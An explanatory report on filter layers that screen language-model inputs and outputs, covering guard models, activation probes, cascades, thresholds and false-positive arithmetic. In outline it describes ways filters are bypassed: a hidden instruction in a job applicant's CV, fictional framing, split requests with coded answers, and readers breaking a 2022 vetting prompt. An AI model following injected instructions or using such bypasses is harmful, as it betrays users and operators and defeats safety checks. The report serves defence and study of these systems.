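# Filter layers for language models: how they screen manipulative prompts and how they fail when many users share them

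## What a filter layer does and what it means to share one

A filter layer is software outside a language model that screens the model's input, output or internal computation and can act on what it finds. Companies that offer products built on language models use filter layers to catch requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or breaking into a network, and attempts to take control of a model through the text it processes. In this report, the base model is the finished language model that answers the user and that the filter protects, although in machine learning the term often means a model that has not yet had safety training. A manipulative prompt is text written to make a base model do what its operator or developer forbids.

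Developers already train base models to refuse such requests, but the training examples never cover everything a model can understand. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes attacks that exploit this gap by putting the request in a form that the model can follow but that its safety training did not include. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives the weakness of refusal training as the reason for adding a separate monitor. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated 10,000 manipulative prompts and tried them on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone blocked 14% of them. With one filter on the input and another on the output, the system blocked more than 95%. The 14% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because the test included many of the most effective attacks then known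 and the model is now two years old.

An operator can also change an external check without retraining the base model. But NIST warns that detection models can themselves be attacked, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards should withhold. The attacker is the user. Jailbreaks can use role-play, encodings, rare languages, or conversations that begin innocently and escalate over many turns. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works for most forbidden requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

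In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, has put hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it.

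The terminology is inconsistent. NIST calls the CV case *indirect* prompt injection and also recognises a *direct* form, in which the user's own text overrides the standing instructions that the application's developer placed before the conversation. The programmer Simon Willison objected to an earlier edition of NIST's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, because it treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. His objection matters for filters, and "prompt injection" alone is best kept for the indirect kind.

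To catch a jailbreak, a filter looks for a forbidden goal behind the user's words. If it finds one, the operator can reasonably refuse the user or act against the account. These methods work poorly against prompt injection. An instruction to approve a candidate for interview is harmless as a subject and is an attack only because it came from the candidate. A filter therefore needs to know where each piece of text came from, and blocking the account would punish the victim. The base model offers little help because, as David C explains, it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. A list of banned phrases also fails, since an attacker can always rephrase. David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed and using ordinary software rules to limit what the model can do when that happens.

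### From moderation services to probes

Filters for language models began as content moderation. In August 2022 OpenAI introduced an improved Moderation endpoint, which let developers using its models check text for free. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers for sexual, hateful and violent text and for text promoting self-harm; their technical paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), adds harassment. These categories concern what a text contains, regardless of who wrote it or why. ChatGPT appeared that November, and users published ways around its refusals on the first day. On December 6, 2022, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, the co-founders of Aligned AI, proposed in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (2022) that a second, fully separate language model vet each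 prompt. It would play a suspicious safety engineer, modelled on the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and answer yes or no to sending the prompt on to ChatGPT. If it answered no, the user would get an error message. The post tests nine prompts with ChatGPT itself as the evaluator, which rejected seven and passed two that looked harmless. Armstrong and Gorman gave a 95% chance that someone would break this exact version within a week, and a 70% chance that variants would still help with the safety of AI short of superintelligence. Readers posted ways past it, many of which made the evaluator misidentify where the user's text ended, in effect an injection attack on the filter. Another reader objected that OpenAI could have made its existing classifier just as cautious by adjusting a threshold.

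The idea of a vetting model lasted. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that a later version blocked at least 99.8% of the successful jailbreaks from one attack method, which resubmits a request with random changes to capitals and punctuation. That method does not target the vetting model, whereas readers in 2022 did. By 2023, guard models had become products in their own right. A guard model is a separate language model or text classifier trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone can download, is an early example. *Bergeron* (2023) argues for external checks because the cost and weakness of safety training push developers to do too little or too much of it. Anthropic based its February 2025 classifiers on a "constitution", a written set of principles that, for example, permits recipes for mustard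 but forbids recipes for mustard gas. A language model used the principles to generate many artificial prompts and answers, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on those. By January 2026, Google was running activation probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, as Kramár and colleagues report. An activation probe is a very small classifier that works on the base model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, instead of on the text.

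### Where a filter sits and what it can do

A filter can sit in four places, and each leaves something out of view.

- On the prompt. The filter scores the user's message before the base model begins, so a block costs little and no part of an answer gets out. Meta's *Prompt Guard 2* works only here. A filter in this position can miss a request that an attacker has scattered in pieces through a long and otherwise harmless text.
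- On retrieved documents and tool results, meaning the web pages, emails, files and program outputs that a model takes in while it works. Prompt injections enter by this route, and a filter that checks only what the user typed never meets them.
- On the answer. The filter scores text as the base model produces it and can stop it partway. If it sees the answer alone, it can miss one in which innocent words stand in for dangerous substances. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it.
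- On the internal activations. A probe reuses computation that the base model has already done, which makes it very cheap. The operator needs access to the model's internals, and a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks it.

Operators often place filters at more than one position. They may also build a cascade, in which a filter that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more.

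When a filter flags something, the operator's software can block it or respond in other ways. It can rewrite the input, for example by paraphrasing it before the base model receives it, though NIST notes that this can be expensive or make the model perform worse. It can send the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called a fallback. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that knows less about dangerous subjects. Or it can let the exchange continue and record it. OpenAI's developer guide suggests filtering content, routing requests to review, and intervening with accounts that submit flagged material. David C recommends logs detailed enough to show failed attempts, because an attacker will probably need several before one works. Stateful monitoring links many messages, sessions or accounts instead of judging each message alone.

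Suppose an operator runs one filter on prompts and an exchange classifier on answers. Each gives a score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A network administrator asks how to find out which of her company's servers still accept an outdated encryption protocol. Because an intruder might ask something similar, the prompt filter gives the message 0.35. That is under the limit, so the base model answers it. The answer is routine maintenance advice, and the exchange classifier's score stays near 0.2. She gets the answer without learning that either filter exists.

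Another user wants to break into a company's network and presents the request as research for a novel. The fictional framing lowers the prompt filter's score to 0.4. The base model's refusal training also fails to stop the request, and the model begins to answer. After a few sentences, the answer contains usable technical detail and the exchange classifier's score passes 0.5. The system cuts the answer off, displays a notice and stores the exchange for a reviewer. A prompt filter limit of 0.3 would have blocked this request before the model answered, but it would also have blocked the administrator's question.

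### Thresholds and errors

The limit in that example is the threshold, the score above which a filter acts. At a given threshold, recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 messages, 20 harmful and 980 harmless.

| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged (of 20) | Harmless messages flagged (of 980) | Recall | False positive rate |
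|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 98 | 95% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 49 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 10 | 60% | 1% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 67 messages, 49 of which are harmless. Even a 5% false positive rate produces this many mistaken flags because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. On a public service, the harmful share is presumably much smaller than 2%, so an even larger proportion of flags would be mistaken.

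Researchers often compare filters by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and a filter that scores at random has 0.5. The messages in the table form 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, so a filter that puts 18,620 of them in the right order has an AUROC of 0.95. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, a filter with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the low false positive rates that a busy service needs.

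For that reason, recall at a stated false positive rate is often more informative. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set their thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless records of a model at work. Their probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test set, and a language model checking the text caught 72.7%. They had picked difficult harmless cases, so the 5% is not an estimate of the false positive rate in everyday traffic. Choosing a threshold also involves judging which error is worse. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for material unrelated to cyberattacks.

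### What the users of one filter share

Whoever makes that judgement usually makes it for many people at once. A shared configuration is one filter with one policy and one threshold, applied to many users. "Multi-user" can mean several things here. The largest case is a provider serving the public, as Anthropic has done with Claude Fable 5 since June 2026. OpenAI's Moderation endpoint is an older example. Markov and colleagues offered the same classifiers to every developer on OpenAI's platform, and they mention a maker of virtual characters and uses in education.

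A company may also run one assistant for all its staff or customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched for the workplace messaging service Slack, lets everyone in a firm use a single Claude "identity" and pass half-finished tasks to one another. According to Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack*, the assistant can draw on earlier conversations in a channel days later. Text that one employee supplies on Monday can therefore affect what the model does for a colleague on Thursday, and a filter that checks only Thursday's message would miss the earlier text.

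In a group chat, several people share one conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) described links that could invite up to twenty people, and a rule that ChatGPT would reduce sensitive content for everyone if any member was under 18. OpenAI is now phasing out the feature, and nobody has been able to create or join a group since July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. In Microsoft Teams chats, Copilot bases its answers on the data that the person asking has permission to see, so access to documents can differ between members of the same conversation.

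Models themselves handle such groups poorly. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that existing interfaces typically merge everyone's messages into a single "user" role, with names only as part of the text. Across 26 models, they found unstable priorities when users' instructions conflicted, and more privacy violations as conversations went on. A filter that receives the same merged transcript also can't reliably tell whether an instruction came from the person it affects or from someone else in the group.

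In all these arrangements the users share a policy, a threshold and exposure to the same bypass. The policy defines what is forbidden, and is the same for a toxicologist, a novelist and a fourteen-year-old unless the operator makes exceptions. One such exception is trusted access, where the operator loosens the filter settings for users or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked.

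The same threshold can produce different error rates for different groups of users. If a security team's ordinary questions score around 0.35 and a cookery site's around 0.02, a threshold of 0.3 blocks most of the team's questions and none of the site's. An average across all users hides this difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that a successor, tested on real traffic without blocking anything, flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 3,800 refusals and 500 flags. Neither figure shows how many were mistaken or whether they fell repeatedly on a few groups of users.

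Shared exposure means that a bypass one person finds will probably work for anyone else behind the same filter who copies it. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a demonstration system with a fixed set of classifiers. The 339 participants who got past at least one question could make their attacks adaptive by adjusting each attempt to what the filter had just blocked. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In live service the company could have watched for accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the filter while the attacks continued, and a repair to a shared filter reaches every user as quickly as a bypass does.

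## How filter layers are built

The work needed to repair a shared filter depends on its design. An operator can add a banned phrase in minutes, but a trained classifier must be retrained on new examples. The designs also differ in how much computation they need for each message. A neural network performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (a number adjusted during training) to process one token (a word or piece of a word). A filter with 86 million parameters therefore needs about 170 million operations per token, and one with 12 billion parameters needs about 24 billion.

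### Word and pattern rules

The filter that takes the least compute compares a message with a list of words or regular expressions, which are patterns that match many variants of a string. It needs no training and runs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, mentions a detector that finds phone numbers and email addresses this way. Manipulative prompts lack the fixed format that makes these strings easy to match.

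In Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), Rob Geada wrote 35 patterns for familiar kinds of attack and tried them on 13 prompts. The patterns correctly blocked three blatant attacks and passed two plainly harmless questions, but they also passed four subtler attacks and blocked four innocent questions about computers and games. Geada picked the prompts to make a point, so these counts are not error rates. But any pattern filter can make such mistakes because it matches wording, and an attacker and a person with a broken laptop can use the same words.

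A filter that uses slightly more computation learns which words matter. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, trained a linear classifier on word frequencies from more than 28,000 labelled prompts. The classifier adds up the learned weights of the words in a prompt, and a word counts for more if it is frequent in that prompt and rare elsewhere. Before scoring, the software removes punctuation, anything else that isn't alphabetic, and common English words, then reduces the remaining words to dictionary forms. This defeats some superficial disguises but also discards information, so an instruction encoded in digits is gone before the classifier runs.

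### Small encoder classifiers

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of encoders, which are language models that process a whole passage at once and return a label or score instead of writing text. The two models have 86 million and 22 million parameters. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta trained them on harmless web text, ordinary prompts, public collections of attacks, and attacks that it generated itself or gathered while testing earlier versions. It also added a penalty to the training objective to discourage overconfidence about the harmless examples. The penalty is meant to keep the highest scores on known kinds of attack even when the surrounding traffic looks unfamiliar, and Meta credits it with a large rise in recall at a 1% false positive rate. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, the larger model takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller one takes 19.3.

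Prompt Guard 2 labels a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Harmful content doesn't affect the label, so a plain request for weapon-making instructions can pass, and an operator needs another filter to catch it. The first version also had a label for any text likely to make a model follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it because it proved too broad to be useful. The hidden line in the job applicant's CV might therefore pass unless it also told the model to disregard the recruiter's instructions.

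The other constraint is that both models accept at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta tells developers to split longer texts and scan the segments in parallel. A 20,000-token report makes 40 segments. If each harmless segment had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the filter would flag about a third of harmless reports of that length. It might also miss an attack spread over several segments, because each segment could look harmless on its own.

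### Guard models with a fixed list of harms

Judging whether a request is harmful takes more general knowledge than spotting an attempted override, and operators often use a larger guard model for it. Many guard models use a fixed list of harm categories. The list for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces, has 13 categories based on a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, including violent crime, defamation, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Such a model takes in a prompt or conversation and generates a short verdict, followed by the category if the verdict is "unsafe".

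Developers train such filters on examples labelled by category, so a filter can only distinguish categories that have enough examples. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a small classifier that runs without a graphics processor, reduces twelve MLCommons hazards to seven categories. There was too little public data on weapons for a separate category, so the classifier combines weapons and violence. As a result, operators can't set a stricter threshold for weapons than for violence.

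A fixed list also doesn't cover a rule that only one operator needs, such as a school's ban on writing pupils' essays. Guard models differ in whether they accept such rules. For a comparison, *OwlSight* (2026) needed to give several guard models its own criteria. Llama Guard 4 accepted them as a custom category, but Qwen3Guard has no input for custom criteria, so *OwlSight* used that model's general verdict of safe or unsafe.

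Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, so it needs about 140 times as many operations per token as the larger of the two Prompt Guard 2 models. *RePolicy* (2026) ran it with a limit of 8,192 input tokens. That is enough for most chats, but agent transcripts are often longer. The median conversation in Alfano and colleagues' training data was 18,600 tokens long.

### Guard models that apply a written policy

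Other guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can change a rule by editing the text instead of retraining the model. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a policy written as a numbered list of rules in ordinary language. The guard model receives the rules as trusted instructions and the conversation as material marked untrusted. It then writes an analysis and names the rules that the conversation broke. The numbers have meaning only within the current policy, so rule 3 can cover medical advice for one operator and refunds for another.

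A model that has learned general ideas of harm may ignore the specific rules it is given. *SingGuard* (2026) counters this with training examples in which the same content has different labels under different rules, so the model cannot score well without using the rules.

One guard model can thus serve many policies, which partly solves the problem of shared configurations. But this takes more computation, because the guard has to process the policy as well as the conversation. If it reasons step by step before its verdict, it has to generate that reasoning too. *LPG* (2026) found that guard models that reason explicitly were more than ten times slower, too slow for real-time screening. SingGuard therefore has three modes. The fast mode returns a label immediately, the slow mode works through the rules one by one, and the hybrid mode starts with a verdict without reasoning and stops there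 if the model is confident.

These guards are also language models processing an attacker's text. Readers broke the 2022 vetting prompt by making the model misjudge where the user's message ended, and AdaGuard's marked region responds to the same weakness. But the marking is still a convention within the text. If David C is right that language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, the guard doesn't enforce one either.

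### Toolkits that chain the checks

Operators rarely write the software around these filters from scratch. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA and Red Hat, uses the term "rail" for each check. A rail can be any function that returns a yes or no answer about a text, from a length limit to a call to another model. When Geada replaced the 35 patterns with an encoder of about 200 million parameters, the filter classified 12 of the 13 prompts correctly, up from 5, and took roughly 90 milliseconds per prompt on a laptop. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) tested a more compute-intensive rail, adapted from NeMo, in which a second language model checks the prompt before the main model receives it.

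Meta uses a similar toolkit, LlamaFirewall, in production. Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis describe it as combining detectors for injections and insecure code with scanners that developers can add by writing a regular expression or a prompt. Rao and colleagues built their own chain, which also stores known attacks. It converts each new prompt to a list of numbers representing its meaning and blocks the prompt if those numbers are close enough to a stored attack's.

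A chain can detect only what its parts detect, and if any part can block a message, their false alarms accumulate.

One NeMo server can hold several configurations. Red Hat gives the example of a company with a separate configuration for each department, where every request specifies which one to apply. This offers protection only if a trusted application chooses the configuration, since users could otherwise pick the least restrictive one.

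### From a constitution to training data

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models specialised for a few very dangerous subjects, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses a written policy to generate their training data. The classifiers don't receive the policy at run time, which reduces the computation needed for each request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave a language model the constitution's restricted categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and its permitted ones, such as school chemistry. The model, which had not been trained to refuse requests, wrote questions in every category, and then harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another language model removed any refusals.

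The team next varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions, and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. It also gave a language model descriptions of attack techniques and had it generate new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns. Finally, the team added harmless prompts and answers, which it collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations.

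The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones, because without them a classifier can learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspect. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly downloadable classifier built on the same idea, uses two kinds of harmless examples. Some resemble a particular harmful request in topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent. These reduce false alarms near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. The rest are everyday requests, which reduce false alarms in ordinary traffic.

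When a new threat appears, the developer can extend the constitution and generate more data without waiting for real examples. But the data is limited to what the constitution covers and the kinds of examples the language model produces. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers improved with more training data, more kinds of variation and larger size.

### Why two classifiers became one

The 2025 system had separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The answer classifier had to work while the base model was still writing, because users expect text to appear immediately. After each token, it estimated how likely the *complete* answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. In the version for chemical weapons, both classifiers were modified copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. Together they added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude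 3.5 Sonnet.

Stopping an answer also depends on ordinary software. In one test, the classifier correctly flagged answers, but a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

One classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer, so a request split into scattered pieces could pass the first, and an answer in coded language could pass the second. An attacker could combine the two methods by having the base model assemble the pieces and answer in coded language. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated some of this and trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code, but attackers still found gaps between the two classifiers.

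Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with the exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens, each time with the full conversation before it. A prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges without special training. Attackers found serious jailbreaks about half as often per attempt. However, the system used 50% more compute because a Haiku-sized model now processed the answers instead of a smaller one.

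### The January 2026 design

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier the second stage of a cascade. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. In the production design, the first stage is an activation probe.

At each token *t*, the base model computes a long list of activations, *hₜ*. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results, together with a constant *b*:

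zₜ = w · hₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

The logit *zₜ* can be any number. The function σ turns it into a probability of harm, *pₜ*. A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 2 means 88%, and a logit of −4 means 2%. The probe uses activations from every layer of the base model, and it performed worse when it used fewer layers.

Two changes to the training made this simple formula good enough for use. The first is smoothing. The training procedure scores each position by the average over a window of 16 tokens:

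z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

One odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless text, and a single flag can stop an answer. Harmful content tends to keep the logit high over many tokens. Averaging over much longer windows made the probe worse. In operation, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

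The second change concerns the labels. Each training example has one label, *y*, for the whole exchange, which is 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if it isn't. But a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Suppose two conversations open with the same polite paragraph and only one goes on to ask for a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score throughout that paragraph, since it leads to harm in half the examples. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how harmful it currently appears to the probe:

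aₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ aₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

The sums run over every position with a full window behind it. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. It equals −log *p* if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. The weights *aₜ* add up to 1, and the parameter τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

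For example, three positions might have smoothed logits of −2, −2 and 3. If the exchange is harmful, an equal average of the three penalties would be 1.43, mostly because of the two low scores at the start. The weighted loss is only 0.08, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise the alarm later with little penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm. The equal average would be 1.10, but the weighted loss is 3.01, so training penalizes a confident false alarm more heavily. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparisons, smoothing and weighting each helped, and the best probe used both.

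In the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores everything. When its score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic in a trial in December 2025, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

With a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 33%. A confident classifier can outweigh the probe, even though the probe's logit has a slightly larger weight.

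Combining the probe with an external classifier works because they make different mistakes. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. On its own, the probe performed almost as well as the Haiku classifier against attacks but flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is one reason to escalate its alarms instead of acting on them directly.

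The arrangement has an obvious weak point because anything the probe scores as harmless never reaches the classifier. An earlier study by much of the same team, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warned that an attacker might need to fool only the weaker first stage. It added that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are integrated into the model that the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* takes the opposite view, that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. The production system did well when people attacked it directly, but they were testing the probe and classifier together rather than the probe alone.

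### What the cascade costs

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation a probe needs on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which they assume has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many. The base model needs around 54 billion by the same rule, so the classifier adds about 15% to the base model's computation and the probe adds less than 0.001%.

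The average compute a cascade uses is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of traffic escalated. With these illustrative figures and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the second stage adds 440 million operations per token on average, while the probe adds only 377 thousand. To save more compute, an operator would have to escalate less traffic or shrink the classifier.

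Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but Cunningham and colleagues report the relative compute used by four systems, setting their version of the older two-classifier design at 100.

| System | What does the checking | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier on prompts, a smaller one on answers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier on the whole exchange | 150 |
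| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier on all traffic, a larger one on about 10% | 27.8 |
| Production design | A probe on all traffic, a classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. The newer second-stage classifier by itself needed about a third as much compute as its predecessor, because of changes in the models and the software around them.

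The last step is easier to explain. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the second, but it ran on all traffic and the second ran on only a tenth, so the first accounted for about 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute removes that 77%. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier instead of 10% then cuts the remaining 23% to about 13% of the original total, and 13% of 27.8 is roughly 3.5.

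These percentages are relative to the older filter's compute, not the base model's. Anthropic estimates that the newer filter adds roughly 1% to the base model's compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first classifiers. The two figures come from different base models, so they give only a rough idea of the reduction.

### Probes for Gemini and for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes check only Gemini's input, and the team's main difficulty was prompt length. A prompt can run to a million tokens, with a harmful request somewhere inside a large body of harmless code. A basic linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99% of such attacks because averaging diluted the signal. A probe that learned which tokens to weight more heavily still missed 88%.

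They solved this by looking at a few tokens at a time. The selected probe passes the activations through a small neural network, computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens, and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't dilute a harmful passage. Although the team had trained this probe only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. Anthropic's running average also addresses the problem of a brief harmful passage in a long text.

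The Gemini cascade has two thresholds, while Anthropic's first stage has one. The system accepts prompts that the probe scores very low and flags those it scores very high without a second check. The uncertain cases between the thresholds, about 8% of prompts, go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to act as a classifier. On a combined measure that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the probe had an error of 2.64% and Flash had an error of 2.04%, but Flash cost more than 10,000 times as much. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error estimates are uncertain enough that their ranking could change, but the cascade would still be far cheaper than Flash alone.

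In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at the developer Reflection AI described a probe of about 350,000 parameters for their model Beam. The probe is recurrent, meaning that it carries a stored state from one token to the next. At each token, it condenses Beam's activations into a small set of features and uses them to update that state, so its score depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Context matters in long agent sessions, where a command to erase a disk may be routine or criminal depending on what came before.

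The training labels are also more precise. Anthropic labelled whole exchanges, whereas Alfano and colleagues split conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million of them. A language model produced the labels by answering a series of questions about each chunk, and any chunk with an uncertain outcome stayed unlabelled. Training on these labels instead of whole-conversation labels made the probe better at locating the harmful part of a conversation, but slightly worse at deciding whether a conversation contained harm. Locating the harm helps the system let a harmless reply through after a harmful request.

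This probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while the text monitor, which used the language model Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 was a general model given a prompt and one call per chunk. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though the text monitor judged whole sessions there. Text monitors also did better on short, isolated requests when the researchers allowed only a few false alarms.

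Alfano and colleagues also measured delays in service, which operation counts leave out. With 64 simultaneous users and Beam running on four graphics processors, adding a probe on a fifth processor reduced total output by only 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared the original four processors instead, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A cascade can avoid some checks that take a lot of compute, but a probe that holds back each token until it has a score slightly delays every user.

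### Who runs the model

All these designs require an operator who controls the user's access to the base model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the full set of its parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a filter. A company that hosts the model for others can still install a filter that its customers can't remove, but that filter doesn't affect copies run elsewhere. Probes have the same limitation, because whoever runs the model can leave the probe out.

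The developer of an open-weight model has to change the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot did so in October 2026 by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

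## What mathematics says about shared filters

When an operator controls access to a model, some consequences of putting many people behind one filter follow from arithmetic alone. The examples below use invented numbers, though a few also use a rate that a developer has reported.

### Rare harm makes most flags wrong

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The filter flags 950 of the harmful exchanges and about 50,000 of the 99,999,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the exchanges it flags are harmful.

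That percentage is the filter's precision. If *h* is the harmful share of exchanges, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = hr / (hr + (1 − h)f)

Odds show more directly what the filter contributes:

odds that a flagged exchange is harmful = h / (1 − h) × r / f

Before the filter runs, the odds of harm are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.0005 = 1,900, raising them to about 1 to 53.

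| Case | Right flags | Mistaken flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| Recall of 100% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2.0% |
| False positive rate of 0.005% | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 harmful exchanges | 9,500 | 50,000 | 16% |

Even perfect recall barely changes the precision. For half of its flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only one in about 105,000 harmless exchanges.

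Psychologists call neglecting such rarity the base-rate fallacy, and it is easier to commit when half the examples in a test set are harmful. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a GPT-4.1 judge looking for one kind of hidden intention in model answers had 82% precision and 99% recall on a balanced set, which implies a false positive rate of about 22%. If only 5% of answers were harmful, its precision would be about 19%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates precision for harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does the same at a rate of 8% for language models that try to predict harmful behaviour. No model it tested both caught at least 75% of the harmful cases and reached 70% precision.

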